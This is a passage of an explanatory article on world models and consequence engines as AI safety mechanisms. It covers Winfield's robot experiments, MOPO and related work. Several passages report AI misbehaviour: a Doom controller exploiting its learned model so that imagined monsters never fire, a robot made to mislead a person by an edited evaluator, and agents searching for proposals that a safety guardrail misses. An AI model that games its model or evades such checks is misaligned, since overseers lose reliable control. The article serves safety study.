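# Machine imagination as a safety mechanism for AI systems

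## What machine imagination is and how it could prevent harm

Machine imagination is an AI system's prediction of what would follow from actions it has not taken, when the system or its developers use that prediction to choose, learn or evaluate behaviour. People routinely do the same. *Agents that imagine and plan* (Pascanu, Weber and colleagues, 2017), a post from the AI laboratory DeepMind, gives the example of someone who puts a glass near the edge of a table, considers whether it might fall, and moves it. *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Weber, Racanière and colleagues, 2017) uses "imagining" to mean reasoning about the future with an internal model. The word "imagination" here does not imply inner experience.

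An AI agent, meaning a program that takes actions as well as answering questions, can work without imagination by running entirely on a policy. A policy is a rule, usually a trained network, that goes straight from what the agent observes to what it does next. Many agents built on large language models still work this way, according to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). A coding agent, for instance, may patch a file without simulating how the change will affect the running program. Such an agent may behave well in situations that its training covered, but it has no step at which it could detect a bad consequence before acting. Imagination is interesting for safety because it adds that step.

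### The three parts

A system that imagines before it acts needs a world model, an outcome evaluator and a planner.

The world model predicts the next state of the environment from the current state and a possible action. The state is whatever describes the situation, such as the files on a disk or the positions of a robot and the people near it. Writing $s_t$ for the state at time $t$ and $a_t$ for the action, the prediction is

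$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = M(s_t, a_t)$$

where the hat marks a predicted quantity. If the outcome is uncertain, $M$ returns probabilities over several next states. Feeding $\hat{s}_{t+1}$ back into $M$ with a further action gives $\hat{s}_{t+2}$, and so on. The resulting chain is a rollout, and the distance it reaches ahead is its horizon.

In practice, the system rarely has access to the true state and must build an internal representation of it from a history of observations. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) points out that this can be dangerous because two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in the one variable that separates a safe action from an unsafe one.

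The outcome evaluator judges the predicted state. It may be a formula, a trained network or a person. For safety it helps to keep two judgements apart, the predicted value $\hat{V}(a)$ of taking an action and its predicted harm $\hat{C}(a)$. The planner then compares the candidates and picks one. As Hamrick (2019), in *Analogues of mental simulation and imagination in deep learning*, observes, a model alone does not produce flexible behaviour, because something has to turn its predictions into actions. A simple safety-minded planner uses the rule

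$$a^* = \arg\max_a \hat{V}(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{C}(a) \le \delta$$

Under this rule, the system discards every action whose predicted harm exceeds the threshold $\delta$, then takes the best of those that remain. Someone has to set $\delta$ and decide what the system should do when no action passes. The obvious defaults are to do nothing or to ask a person.

### An example with invented numbers

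Suppose an agent looks after a server whose disk is nearly full. It can take three actions, and for each one it predicts a benefit and a probability of irreversible loss, meaning destroying data that nobody can restore. The figures are made up for illustration.

| Action | Predicted space freed | Predicted probability of irreversible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the folder of old project archives | 80 GB | 0.20 |
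| Compress last year's logs and remove the originals | 45 GB | 0.01 |
| Empty the cache of downloaded software | 30 GB | 0.001 |

Without a harm threshold, the agent deletes the archives because that has the largest benefit, 80 GB. Setting $\delta = 0.02$ rules out that option, so the agent compresses the logs instead. A stricter threshold of 0.005 leaves the cache as the only option.

A designer could instead subtract a penalty for expected loss from the benefit. If a loss counts as heavily as 100 GB of space, deleting the archives scores 80 − 20 = 60 and deleting the logs scores 45 − 1 = 44, so the agent still deletes the archives. It chooses the logs only if a loss counts for more than about 184 GB. A large enough benefit can always outweigh the penalty, which a threshold prevents. However, this threshold is crude because it treats a 1% chance of losing the payroll records the same as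 a 1% chance of losing a duplicate photograph.

What the threshold limits also matters. Wang and colleagues distinguish a cap on average cost, a cap on the probability of an event, and a rule that every run must satisfy. The disk agent caps probability separately for each decision. If it takes a hundred independent actions that each carry a 1% risk, the chance of at least one irreversible loss is about 63%, even though every action passed the check.

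File deletion also shows why waiting for feedback is a poor substitute for prediction. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) notes that deleting a file can change the state of a system without producing any informative output. If the file is a contract, for example, nobody may notice the loss until they look for it weeks later. To predict this harm, either the rollout has to extend that far ahead, or the evaluator has to recognise the loss in the predicted state immediately after the deletion.

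### Predictions in words

A language model can act as a world model by describing the consequences of an action in words, whereas a robot's world model might predict positions and speeds. Given the current state of a disk and a proposed command, the language model writes what would be true afterwards. For a command that deletes a folder, it might write that the folder is gone, 80 GB are free, and the only signed copies of last year's contracts have been deleted. Li and colleagues call such systems text world models, and their definition covers predicted web pages, terminal output and the replies of a human user. In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025), a language model describes both the next state and the immediate reward of each candidate action in plain language, so one network supplies the prediction and part of the evaluation. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents a single language model that simulates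 seven kinds of environment, including the command-line terminal and the operating system.

People can read a forecast written in words and check or correct it, which is much harder with the compressed numerical states inside many other world models. However, Li and colleagues note that free-form description does little to enforce consistency or completeness. A fluent forecast can therefore leave out an important file.

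### Three uses, three ways to prevent harm

Wang and colleagues separate three ways in which a world model can influence behaviour, and each would prevent harm at a different point.

A system that plans with a model uses its predictions while it is deciding, as the disk agent does. Just before it would act, the agent predicts the loss and picks a different action. A system that plans this way can respond to a situation that nobody foresaw in training, provided its world model predicts that situation correctly. Planning also slows the system down, because it must run its rollouts before it can act.

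Learning from imagined experience lets an agent make mistakes during training, such as deleting an archive in a simulated rollout, and uses the results to adjust its policy. Oh (2026) explains in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* that practice in the real world can be expensive, slow or unsafe, especially for robots and cars. Once trained, the agent may act without using the world model. This lets it act quickly, but Wang and colleagues warn that its policy can retain biases from the imagined experience, with no new predictions to correct them.

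The remaining use is evaluation, in which the model issues no actions. Developers run a candidate policy inside it, generate test situations and compare how different versions behave, so they can reject a policy that wrecks the simulated server before it reaches the real one. A simulator with the same blind spots as the agent will miss the mistakes those blind spots cause. According to Wang and colleagues, how far developers can trust a good result depends on whether the evaluating model is sufficiently independent of the system under test and whether the simulated conditions cover those of actual use.

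### Origins of the idea

The idea that prediction makes an organism safer predates the field of AI. In *The Nature of Explanation*, the Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) described thinking as translating outside events into symbols, reasoning from these to further symbols, and translating the results back into events. This process lets an engineer establish that a bridge will bear a train without building a series of bridges and driving trains over them. Craik argued that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions can try out alternatives and react in a "much fuller, safer, and more competent manner". He extended the point to animals, which can represent a danger before it arrives and avoid it without repeated bitter experience.

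*The Role of Language in Intelligence* (Dennett, 1994) ranks creatures by how they weed out bad designs or actions. Darwinian creatures have fixed designs, and natural selection kills off those with bad ones. Skinnerian creatures, named after the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, try actions one by one and repeat those that work, which Dennett considers a fine capacity as long as an early error doesn't kill them. Popperian creatures first test possible actions in an inner environment. They are named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who said that this "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". Dennett added that such testing is worthwhile only if the inner environment contains a great deal of information about the outer one, a requirement that applies directly to machines.

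DeepMind's imagination-augmented agents applied the idea to deep learning in 2017. Weber and colleagues tested them on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so a single push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. Before each move, the agent imagined one future for every available action. With five-step rollouts it solved 85% of levels, compared with less than 60% for a standard agent with no world model and 70% for a larger version of that agent. As a control, the team replaced the world model with a dummy that returned the current picture unchanged, keeping the network's size and amount of computation the same. This version performed far worse than the full agent, so the gain came from the predictions. Levels take about fifty steps, but looking five steps ahead was enough to expose moves from which the agent could not recover.

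This result is at most suggestive evidence about safety, because spoiling a puzzle hurts nobody. The agents also needed about 300 million frames of actual play, including up to 100 million to prepare the world model, before they pulled ahead. Imagination reduced the mistakes per level, but the agents still needed real experience, including mistakes. Where even one real accident is too many, the data for the world model have to come from elsewhere, such as records of past accidents or the behaviour of careful people.

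### The case for imagination and what it depends on

Learning by trial and error is acceptable only when the learner and everyone around it can recover from the errors. Nobody can undo some errors, such as deleting the only copy of a file or hitting a person with a vehicle, so a warning is useful only if it comes before the act. A written safety rule can provide that warning for hazards its writers anticipated. Prediction could in principle cover other hazards too, because it starts from the situation at hand.

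It delivers this only if three conditions hold: the prediction is right, the evaluation is right, and the system acts on both.

No world model is right about everything. Craik observed that any working model must break down somewhere because it differs from the thing it imitates. An error matters when it changes the decision, which Wang and colleagues call a decision-critical error. If the disk agent predicts an archive risk of 0.10 when the true figure is 0.20, its decision stays the same because both are above the threshold. If it predicts 0.015, the archives pass the check, and the agent chooses them because they offer the most space. A planner can make matters worse by seeking out options that its world model is too optimistic about, a problem known as model exploitation.

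Language models have particular trouble predicting outcomes. A real computer system may be too large to describe in one prompt, and *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) notes that a fixed description may therefore omit the evidence that determines the outcome (for the disk agent, that no other copy exists). *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) also tested language models as world models for agents that operate computers, and found that they captured the next state well but that their performance fell rapidly over full procedures.

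Accurate prediction doesn't prevent harm if the evaluator overlooks it. The world model may correctly predict that the contracts will vanish, but an evaluator that counts only free gigabytes will still approve the action. Wang and colleagues distinguish between hazards missing from the criteria and hazards that the criteria include but the model underestimates. Better training data can fix only the second problem. Designers must decide what belongs in the criteria. The roboticist Alan Winfield explained in Robohub's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (2014) that a "bad" consequence might mean one that is unsafe, unethical or forbidden by an industrial standard, depending on what the designers want from the robot.

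The last condition is harder to meet than it sounds. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine AI models that handle both images and text the option of simulating an action before taking it. In the tasks that required action, such as crossing a frozen lake without falling in or playing Sokoban, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were correct. Most of the models still did worse on average with the simulator than without it, with the GPT-5 family as the exception, which suggests the problem was how the models used the predictions. Across all the tasks, which also included questions about images, some models called the simulator less than 1% of the time, and agents misused about 15% of the predicted rollouts. They would simulate a single future without exploring alternatives, or override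 the simulation with their own confident reasoning. These models were of the GPT-5 generation and earlier, and newer ones may use such a tool better.

Part of the explanation may be how developers connect prediction to action. According to *WMLLM* (2026), most existing methods use a language model's predictions to help with evaluation or planning, and few let them directly constrain the choice of action. Instructing an agent to simulate first does not fix this, because the agent can still misread or ignore the result. A predictive guardrail forecasts the consequences of each proposed action and can block it, so the agent cannot act on a misreading or ignore the forecast.

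## Robots that simulate their next moves: Winfield's experiments

Alan Winfield and his colleagues built an early check of this kind, which they called a consequence engine, into small wheeled research robots called e-pucks. In *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014), Winfield, Blum and Liu tested whether the engine could keep a robot, and other robots standing in for people, out of a hole in the floor.

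### How the consequence engine works

The engine is a robot simulator that runs alongside the robot's controller. It sits outside the main control loop, so the robot can still drive around normally without it. About every half second, the engine goes through these steps:

1. It takes the current position and heading of the robot and of anything moving nearby from a tracking system, and sets up the simulation to match.
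2. It simulates the robot carrying out one possible action while the others continue to move.
3. An outcome evaluator scores the predicted danger to the robot and to each of the others.
4. The engine resets the simulation and tries the next action.
5. After testing every action, it passes the results to the controller, which picks one.

The simulator's speed limits how many actions the engine can test. The team used the open-source simulator Stage, which ran about 600 times faster than real time, so half a second of computing gave about 300 seconds of simulated time. That was enough to simulate about 30 actions for ten seconds each. Each action was to drive to one point on a 6 by 5 grid, which covered a square metre around the hole and the robot's goal. In ten seconds, the robots standing in for people travelled about 70 cm, and the robot with the engine could travel up to a metre.

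In his Robohub article, Winfield stressed that the engine does not control the robot. It inhibits actions with bad consequences and leaves the controller to choose among the others. This is enough for a robot that only has to protect itself, but a robot that has to rescue someone needs another rule.

### The rule for choosing an action

Suppose a robot and a person are both heading for a hole, and the robot can go ahead left, go straight ahead, go ahead right or stand still. The evaluator scores each outcome from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), with 4 for a low-speed collision. Winfield and colleagues gave these scores as an illustration:

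| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with the person before she reaches the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls into the hole |

Writing $r(a)$ for the danger to the robot and $h(a)$ for the danger to the person if the robot takes action $a$, the rule allows the set of actions

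$$A = \begin{cases} \{a : r(a) \text{ is safe}\} & \text{if } h(a) \text{ is the same for every } a \\ \arg\min_a h(a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If nothing the robot does affects the person, it considers only its own safety. Otherwise, it takes whichever action is least dangerous for the person. In the table that leaves only "ahead right", so the robot drives into her path. The engine still works by ruling actions out, but ruling out all but one has the same effect as a command.

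Winfield and colleagues compared the rule to the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human or allow harm through inaction. They did not claim that an ethicist would accept the robot as ethical. Taken literally, the rule is extreme. The robot would have to drive straight ahead into the hole even if that lowered the danger to the person only from 10 to 9.9, as long as no other action helped her.

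The physical robots used a softer version. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) reports that they rated each action by a weighted sum of scores for its distance from the goal, the danger to the robot, the danger to the "humans" and how close it brought the robot to them. The robot's behaviour therefore depended on the weights the designers chose.

### One person to rescue, then two

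The team marked out a virtual hole, 60 cm square, in a 2.2 by 1.8 metre arena. Robot A had the consequence engine and received the hole's position. Robot H, the proxy human, had no engine and could not detect the hole. When alone, robot A steered around the hole to its goal every time.

Winfield and colleagues then sent robot H straight towards the hole. As soon as the engine predicted that H would fall in, A left its route and drove towards H. This triggered H's obstacle avoidance, so H turned away, and A went on to its goal. A prevented the fall in every run. The method depended on H swerving, which a person looking at a phone might not do.

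The engine's model of H was crude. It assumed that H would continue in a straight line at its current speed. H did not drive perfectly straight, but the engine discarded its old predictions every half second and started again from H's measured position, so the errors shrank as A got closer. A rough world model can be good enough if the system corrects its predictions often and still has time to act.

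A third trial added a second proxy human, H2, at the same distance from the hole as H. Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014) reports that, over 33 runs, robot A saved one of the two in 16, both in 3 and neither in 14.

A clearly had time to save one of them. The team's videos showed that A sometimes started towards one robot, then switched to the other and lost the time it needed to reach either. Winfield called this dithering. The engine chose afresh every half second and kept no memory of its last decision, so a slight change in the robots' positions could reverse its choice. Chance also contributed to the successes. The robots' starting positions and times were never exactly the same, and in some runs this made the engine detect one danger earlier, giving A a head start.

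The world model correctly predicted that both robots were in danger. The fault was in the planner. Each rollout simulated A carrying out one action for the full ten seconds, but A could abandon that action after half a second. The robot's model of itself was wrong in this respect, because the simulation included a copy of A's ordinary controller but did not account for the engine choosing again.

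Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a rule for choosing between H and H2 because they held that such a rule should rest on ethics, not engineering. That is reasonable for deciding whom to save, but a designer could require the robot to continue a rescue it has begun without ranking one person above another. For example, the robot could switch only if the new target were better by some margin. However, it would then respond more slowly when its first prediction turned out to be wrong.

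### The corridor experiment

The next experiment tested whether the engine could keep a robot safe in a crowd. In *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018) sent an e-puck along a corridor 2.2 metres long and 1 metre wide. Five other e-pucks, representing inattentive pedestrians, drove straight ahead at random speeds and turned away from obstacles. The first e-puck had to reach the far end while staying at least 22 cm from every other robot.

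Each possible destination had a base value, which was higher for destinations closer to the far end. If a rollout brought another robot within 22 cm, the engine subtracted a penalty, typically a hundred times the largest base value. No amount of progress could make up for this, so the penalty worked much like a harm threshold. However, every dangerous action received the same penalty, so if all the available actions were dangerous, the one that made the most progress would score highest, even if another was less dangerous.

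For comparison, the team used a robot with plain obstacle avoidance. It drove straight for the goal and swerved only when its infrared sensors detected something a few centimetres away. The two methods started from matching positions in 54 pairs of runs with physical robots and 88 pairs in simulation. The averages were:

| Measure | Real robots, avoidance only | Real robots, with engine | Simulated, avoidance only | Simulated, with engine |
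|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time with another robot within 22 cm | 25.2% | 2.0% | 22.3% | 0.3% |
| Distance travelled | 1.93 m | 2.65 m | 1.93 m | 2.45 m |
| Time taken | 19.6 s | 31.6 s | 25.3 s | 35.8 s |

With real robots, the engine cut the share of time the robot spent in danger by about 92%, but the robot travelled 37% further and took 61% longer. Winfield (2018) wrote in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* that the likelihood of another robot coming too close falls to zero, which is nearly true of the simulated runs but overstates the result for the physical ones.

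The comparison also favours the engine. The simpler robot avoided actual collisions but was not programmed to keep 22 cm away from anything. It also lacked the engine's information about the other robots, which came from a motion-capture system and an exact copy of their control program. The experiment shows that prediction can maintain a safety distance in a moving crowd, but not that it prevents more collisions or would outperform a reactive robot with longer-range sensors.

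Blum and colleagues also found that looking further ahead is not always safer. Prediction errors grow with time, and a long enough rollout among moving robots will almost certainly contain a dangerous moment. Every action then looks unsafe, and the robot is effectively paralysed. They therefore varied the simulation horizon between 7.5 and 15 seconds. After a safe rollout, the engine lengthened that action's horizon by 50% for the next update. After a dangerous one, it shortened the horizon by 20% and immediately reran the simulation. This keeps the robot moving, but the forecast can miss a danger more than 7.5 seconds away.

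The other robots in the corridor made no predictions. In Winfield's follow-up, which he calls the pedestrian experiment, two robots with consequence engines approached each other, and each engine assumed that the other robot would keep moving as it was. They passed smoothly in four of five runs. In the fifth, both turned the same way to avoid each other, as two people might on a pavement, and took a moment to resolve it. Both forecasts were wrong because each robot changed course in response to its own forecast. Five runs are too few to show how often this would happen, but the problem matters for any robot that shares a space with people, because people also make predictions.

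### Why a safe robot might need a model of itself

Winfield (2014) argued in *Robots with Internal Models* that safe autonomous robots may not be achievable without some form of self-awareness. He meant this in a functional sense, in which the robot has a model of itself in its surroundings and uses it to choose what to do. He did not claim that such a robot would be sentient.

Engineers normally make a robot safe by listing its hazards in advance, which has the same limit as written safety rules. In a busy hospital corridor, the robot also has to identify hazards as they arise. Whether something is a hazard often depends on what the robot does next. A hole, for example, is dangerous only if the robot is going to drive into it. To identify such hazards, the robot has to predict its own movements and those of everything around it, so it needs a model of itself.

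This claim is persuasive for robots that must move quickly among people, but weaker for safe robots in general. Blum and colleagues list the usual precautions: driving very slowly, flashing lights, and stopping when a sensor detects someone. A robot with these precautions can be safe without simulating anything, although people then have to do much of the work of avoiding collisions. They also cite earlier research in which purely reactive robots did better than predictive ones on simple navigation tasks.

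Winfield added that a consequence engine cannot make a robot less safe, provided it only rules actions out. If the engine wrongly rejects a safe action, the robot is more cautious than it needs to be. If it wrongly accepts an unsafe one, the robot may take that action, but it would have done the same without the engine.

This reasoning fails when the two mistakes happen together, so a veto reduces the harm from bad forecasts but does not eliminate it. Suppose the controller would have stopped safely, but the engine wrongly rejects stopping and wrongly accepts a left turn. The robot then turns into a hazard it would otherwise have avoided. The guarantee also does not cover the rescue rule, which deliberately sends the robot into danger.

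Winfield acknowledged practical obstacles. The e-pucks were simple enough to simulate at 600 times real time, but he cited a complex humanoid called ECCE-Robot whose internal simulation ran at about a quarter of real time on a workstation, too slow to warn of anything. He also wrote that a safety system is worthless unless someone can formally show that it is safe. He thought engineers might be able to verify the engine, because the same inputs always produce the same outputs, but doubted that they could fully validate a whole robot in an unpredictable environment.

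### The dark side of ethical robots

*An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) separates simulation and evaluation into different modules. Even if the simulation's predictions are perfect, what the robot uses them for depends on how the evaluation module reduces the predicted outcomes to a single number. This calculation determines which ethical rules the robot follows.

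In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) showed how much depends on that number. They used two NAO robots, humanoids about 60 cm tall. One played a human who had to choose between two buttons without knowing which was correct. The other played her assistant, who knew. Each player received a reward for choosing correctly and a penalty for choosing wrongly.

About once a second, the assistant used the human's direction of movement to work out which button she was approaching. It then predicted the result of each of five actions: doing nothing, going to the left or right button, and pointing to the left or right button. In its world model, she would go wherever the assistant pointed.

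For each predicted outcome, the evaluator measured the final distance $d$ of the human, and of the assistant, from the wrong button. It converted each distance to a desirability score:

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(d - 0.25)}}$$

With distances in metres, someone who ends up on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and someone who ends up a metre away scores more than 0.99. Writing $q_h$ for the human's score and $q_e$ for the assistant's, the researchers built three versions of the robot by changing one line of code:

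| Version | Score to maximise | If the human heads for the correct button | If she heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | $q_h$ | Does nothing | Points to the correct button, and she switches |
| Competitive | $q_e$ | Goes to the correct button and blocks her | Goes to the correct button and leaves her to lose |
| Aggressive | $-q_h$ | Points to the wrong button, and she switches | Does nothing |

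All three versions had the same world model and considered the same five actions. Knowing that a person will follow a pointing arm is equally useful for helping her and for misleading her. A better forecast makes the robot better at whatever its evaluator rewards. The aggressive version made the human lose only because of a minus sign in its evaluator, and it gained nothing for itself by doing so.

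Vanderelst and Winfield called the result "hardly surprising", and the code change only confirms what the formulas already imply. They were concerned about who might make such a change. A manufacturer could build in subtle behaviour that exploits customers. If the ethical settings are adjustable, a user or technician could move them outside acceptable limits, by accident or on purpose. The risk they considered most serious was that hackers could alter the rules across an entire fleet of driverless cars.

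They considered encrypting the rules, or having the robot check them against a secure server and switch off its ethical behaviour if the check failed, but thought neither would stop a determined attacker willing to steal the keys. They concluded that even with strong ethical governance, the risk of unscrupulous people compromising a robot's ethics raised "serious doubts" about putting ethical decision-making into real safety-critical robots.

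In a blog post about the same experiments, Winfield (2016) argued that people should build ethical robots because the benefits far outweighed the risks. He had changed his mind by 2018, when Robohub published *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*.

The experiment supports part of the conclusion by showing that someone who can edit the evaluator can turn the robot against its user with almost no effort. It did not test how hard it is to gain that access. Vanderelst and Winfield acknowledged that hackers can also attack robots without explicit ethics, but argued that those robots are much harder to turn into weapons, a claim they did not test. Keeping the ethical rules in one small module makes an attack easier, but it also lets engineers inspect and verify that module separately from the rest of the robot, as Vanderelst and Winfield had pointed out in 2017.

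The e-puck experiments suggest one way to limit the damage. Infrared collision avoidance ran on each robot independently of the engine, so it would still have operated even if the engine's scores had been reversed. A safeguard like this would not have helped the human in the button game, because the aggressive robot harmed her through misleading advice, not physical contact.

### What later work has added

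These early demonstrations took place under favourable conditions. The team wrote the world models by hand, an external tracking system supplied the positions, and the e-pucks' simulator ran on a laptop connected by Wi-Fi. Blum and colleagues named onboard sensing and learned world models as the next steps. *Experiments in Artificial Culture* (2021) lists robots that use the engine to imitate another robot's goals, and a proposal for robots that tell each other stories by sharing simulated sequences of actions. Both extend the idea but do not bring it closer to use among people. In a June 2025 talk, *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, Winfield said that there were still no ethical robots in the real world and probably would not be for some years.

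More recent systems still check an action before taking it, but may not use a physical simulation to do so. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) describes a robot arm whose governor uses a trained network to estimate a risk score from a description of the task. If the score is below a threshold, the arm carries out the task. Otherwise, it moves to a safe pose. The arm therefore has a set action to take when the check fails, which the corridor robot lacked. The evaluation used simulated task descriptions, so it is weak evidence about a physical arm working near people.

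*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) tests for hazards that were absent from the e-puck experiments. In some of its simulated scenes, the robot lacks the information to tell whether a command is safe and should defer the decision. In others, the robot completes the task without incident but leaves something dangerous behind, as it might by putting a box down at the top of a dark staircase. As with the deleted contract, the harm may come long after a ten-second rollout ends, so the evaluator would have to recognise the box itself as a hazard.

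## When planning exploits errors in the imagined world

Winfield's team wrote the e-pucks' world model by hand, and the engine chose among about 30 actions. Many newer systems learn their world models from data and search them much more thoroughly. A learned model has errors that nobody has identified, and a thorough search tends to find them. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes a clear early case, in which an agent survived in an imagined video game by moving so that the imagined monsters stopped shooting.

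### The monsters that would not fire

The game is a scene from the shooter Doom in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to a limit of 2,100 (about a minute). The task counts as solved if the average score over 100 games is above 750.

The system had three components:

1. A vision network compressed each picture into 64 numbers.
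2. A memory network predicted the next 64 numbers, and whether the player would die, from the current numbers, the action and a running summary of the game so far.
3. A controller with only 1,088 parameters chose each action from the compressed picture and the summary.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained the first two networks on them. The memory network predicted both what came next and when the player died, so it could replace the game during training. They trained the controller entirely inside these predictions, using an evolutionary search that favoured the longest-surviving controllers, and then ran it in the real game.

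In the first attempts, the controller moved in a way that kept the imagined monsters from firing any fireballs during some rollouts. When a fireball did start to form, the controller could move so that it vanished, which does not work in the real game. The world model had learned from recordings of random play, and the controller had steered it into situations that those recordings did not cover. Ha and Schmidhuber also pointed out that the controller received the memory network's internal state, which is like letting a player see inside the game engine. This made it easier for the search to find ways to manipulate the simulation.

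Their remedy was to make the simulation less predictable. The memory network gives probabilities for several possible next states, and the simulation draws one at random. A setting called the temperature, $\tau$, controls how random the draw is. At a low temperature, the simulation almost always produces the likeliest outcome. At a high one, fireballs fly more erratically, and a trick that depends on an exact response from the model often fails. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures (the ± figures are standard deviations):

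| Temperature | Score in the world model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers were nearly perfect in the imagined game but slightly worse in the real one than random play, which scores about 210. At 0.10 they needed no trick to survive, because the imagined monsters never fired, whatever the player did. At 1.15 the controller did better in the real game than in the model because it had practised in a harder world. A temperature of 1.30 gave a lower average than 1.15 but much steadier results.

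No one could have picked the setting of 1.15 from the imagined scores, since they were highest where the controllers were worst. Ha and Schmidhuber found it by testing the controllers in the real game, where dying harms no one. Developers of a system that could injure someone would need another way to choose the setting.

Other kinds of AI system also find unintended solutions. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) present 26 accounts of systems that surprised their developers, some by exploiting loopholes in the task or its scoring. They argue that building systems on large foundation models has not removed this tendency and can make it worse.

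### Why a search picks out the errors

Any procedure that picks the option with the highest predicted value will favour options whose value the model overestimates, even if the agent does not intend to cheat.

Suppose a planner compares $n$ plans that are all equally good, with true value $V$. The model predicts

$$\hat{V}_i = V + \varepsilon_i$$

for plan $i$, where the errors $\varepsilon_i$ are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model has no overall bias, but the planner picks the highest prediction, which belongs to the plan with the largest error. On average, the model overrates the winner by about 1.5 if there are 10 plans, 2.5 if there are 100, and 3.2 if there are 1,000. Searching harder makes the forecast for the chosen plan less accurate, even though the model has not changed.

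A high score usually reflects, in part, a better plan. If the plans' true values vary as widely as the model's errors, the best-looking of 100 plans is about 1.8 standard deviations better than average, and the model overrates it by about the same amount. Planning still helps, but the planner should expect less than the model predicts. An error that affects every plan equally doesn't change which plan is chosen, but it can still let a harmful plan pass a fixed safety threshold.

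The calculation also assumes that the planner draws its plans independently of the model's errors. Some planners instead start with one plan and repeatedly adjust it to raise the predicted value, which may push the plan toward those errors. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) explains that this can produce action sequences unlike the expert behaviour the model learned from. These sequences lead to states that were rare or absent in its training data, where its errors are large.

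A model can therefore be accurate on ordinary data but unsafe to plan with. Wang and colleagues make the general point that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety. Developers usually measure accuracy on situations like those in the training data, but the planner may choose a plan precisely because it leads to different ones. Having a person judge the imagined outcomes does not remove the problem, because a search can also find outcomes that only look good to that person.

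### Repeated attempts and long rollouts

A predictive guardrail faces a similar problem if the agent can keep making proposals. Suppose it misses 5% of harmful proposals. If an agent makes ten harmful proposals, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

This assumes that the guardrail has the same 5% chance of missing each proposal, independently. If the agent repeats one proposal and the guardrail always gives the same answer to the same input, the chance stays at 5%. If the agent changes its proposals in response to each refusal, the chance can rise above 40%, because the agent is in effect searching for a harmful proposal that the guardrail misses. Designers can limit the number of attempts. If the system stops the agent and calls a person after two refusals, the chance that a harmful proposal gets through falls to about 10% under the original assumptions.

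Errors also build up within a single rollout. If each predicted step is right 95% of the time, the chance that ten steps are all right is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. For fifty steps it is about 8%. Keeping a ten-step rollout fully correct 90% of the time would require about 99% accuracy at each step.

These figures assume that errors are independent and equally likely at every step. In practice, an error at one step gives the model a wrong starting point for the next, which can make further errors more likely. However, many errors do not affect the decision, and a system can discard old predictions and start again from new observations, as the e-pucks did every half second. When a system cannot do this, its distant forecasts are less trustworthy. In tests, software agents predicted risks less accurately the further ahead they looked.

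Long rollouts and wide searches each amplify the errors caused by the other. If each step adds an independent error with standard deviation 1 to a plan's predicted value, the error over ten steps has a standard deviation of about 3.2. The predicted value of the best-looking of 100 equally good plans is then too high by about 7.9 on average, compared with 2.5 for single-step plans.

### Penalising what the model does not know

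An influential remedy is to penalize the planner for relying on predictions that may be wrong. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) developed this approach for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of records and cannot try anything in the real environment. This avoids dangerous trial and error, but the agent gets no new experience to correct the world model's mistakes.

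MOPO trains an ensemble, meaning several world models that learn separately from the same records. Each predicts a range of outcomes, and MOPO takes the widest spread predicted by any of them as its measure of model uncertainty, $u(s,a)$, for taking action $a$ in state $s$. Other methods measure how much the models disagree with one another. MOPO then replaces the predicted reward $\hat{r}$ with

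$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = \hat{r}(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. To return to the disk agent with invented numbers, suppose deleting an unfamiliar folder promises 60 GB with an uncertainty of 30, while deleting a familiar one promises 40 GB with an uncertainty of 2. With $\lambda = 1$ the scores are 30 and 38, so the agent deletes the familiar folder.

Yu and colleagues proved that this works if $u$ is never smaller than the model's true error, measured in a suitable way, and $\lambda$ is large enough. Writing $J(\pi)$ for the total reward that policy $\pi$ earns in reality and $\tilde{J}(\pi)$ for its total in the penalised model,

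$$J(\pi) \ge \tilde{J}(\pi) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi$$

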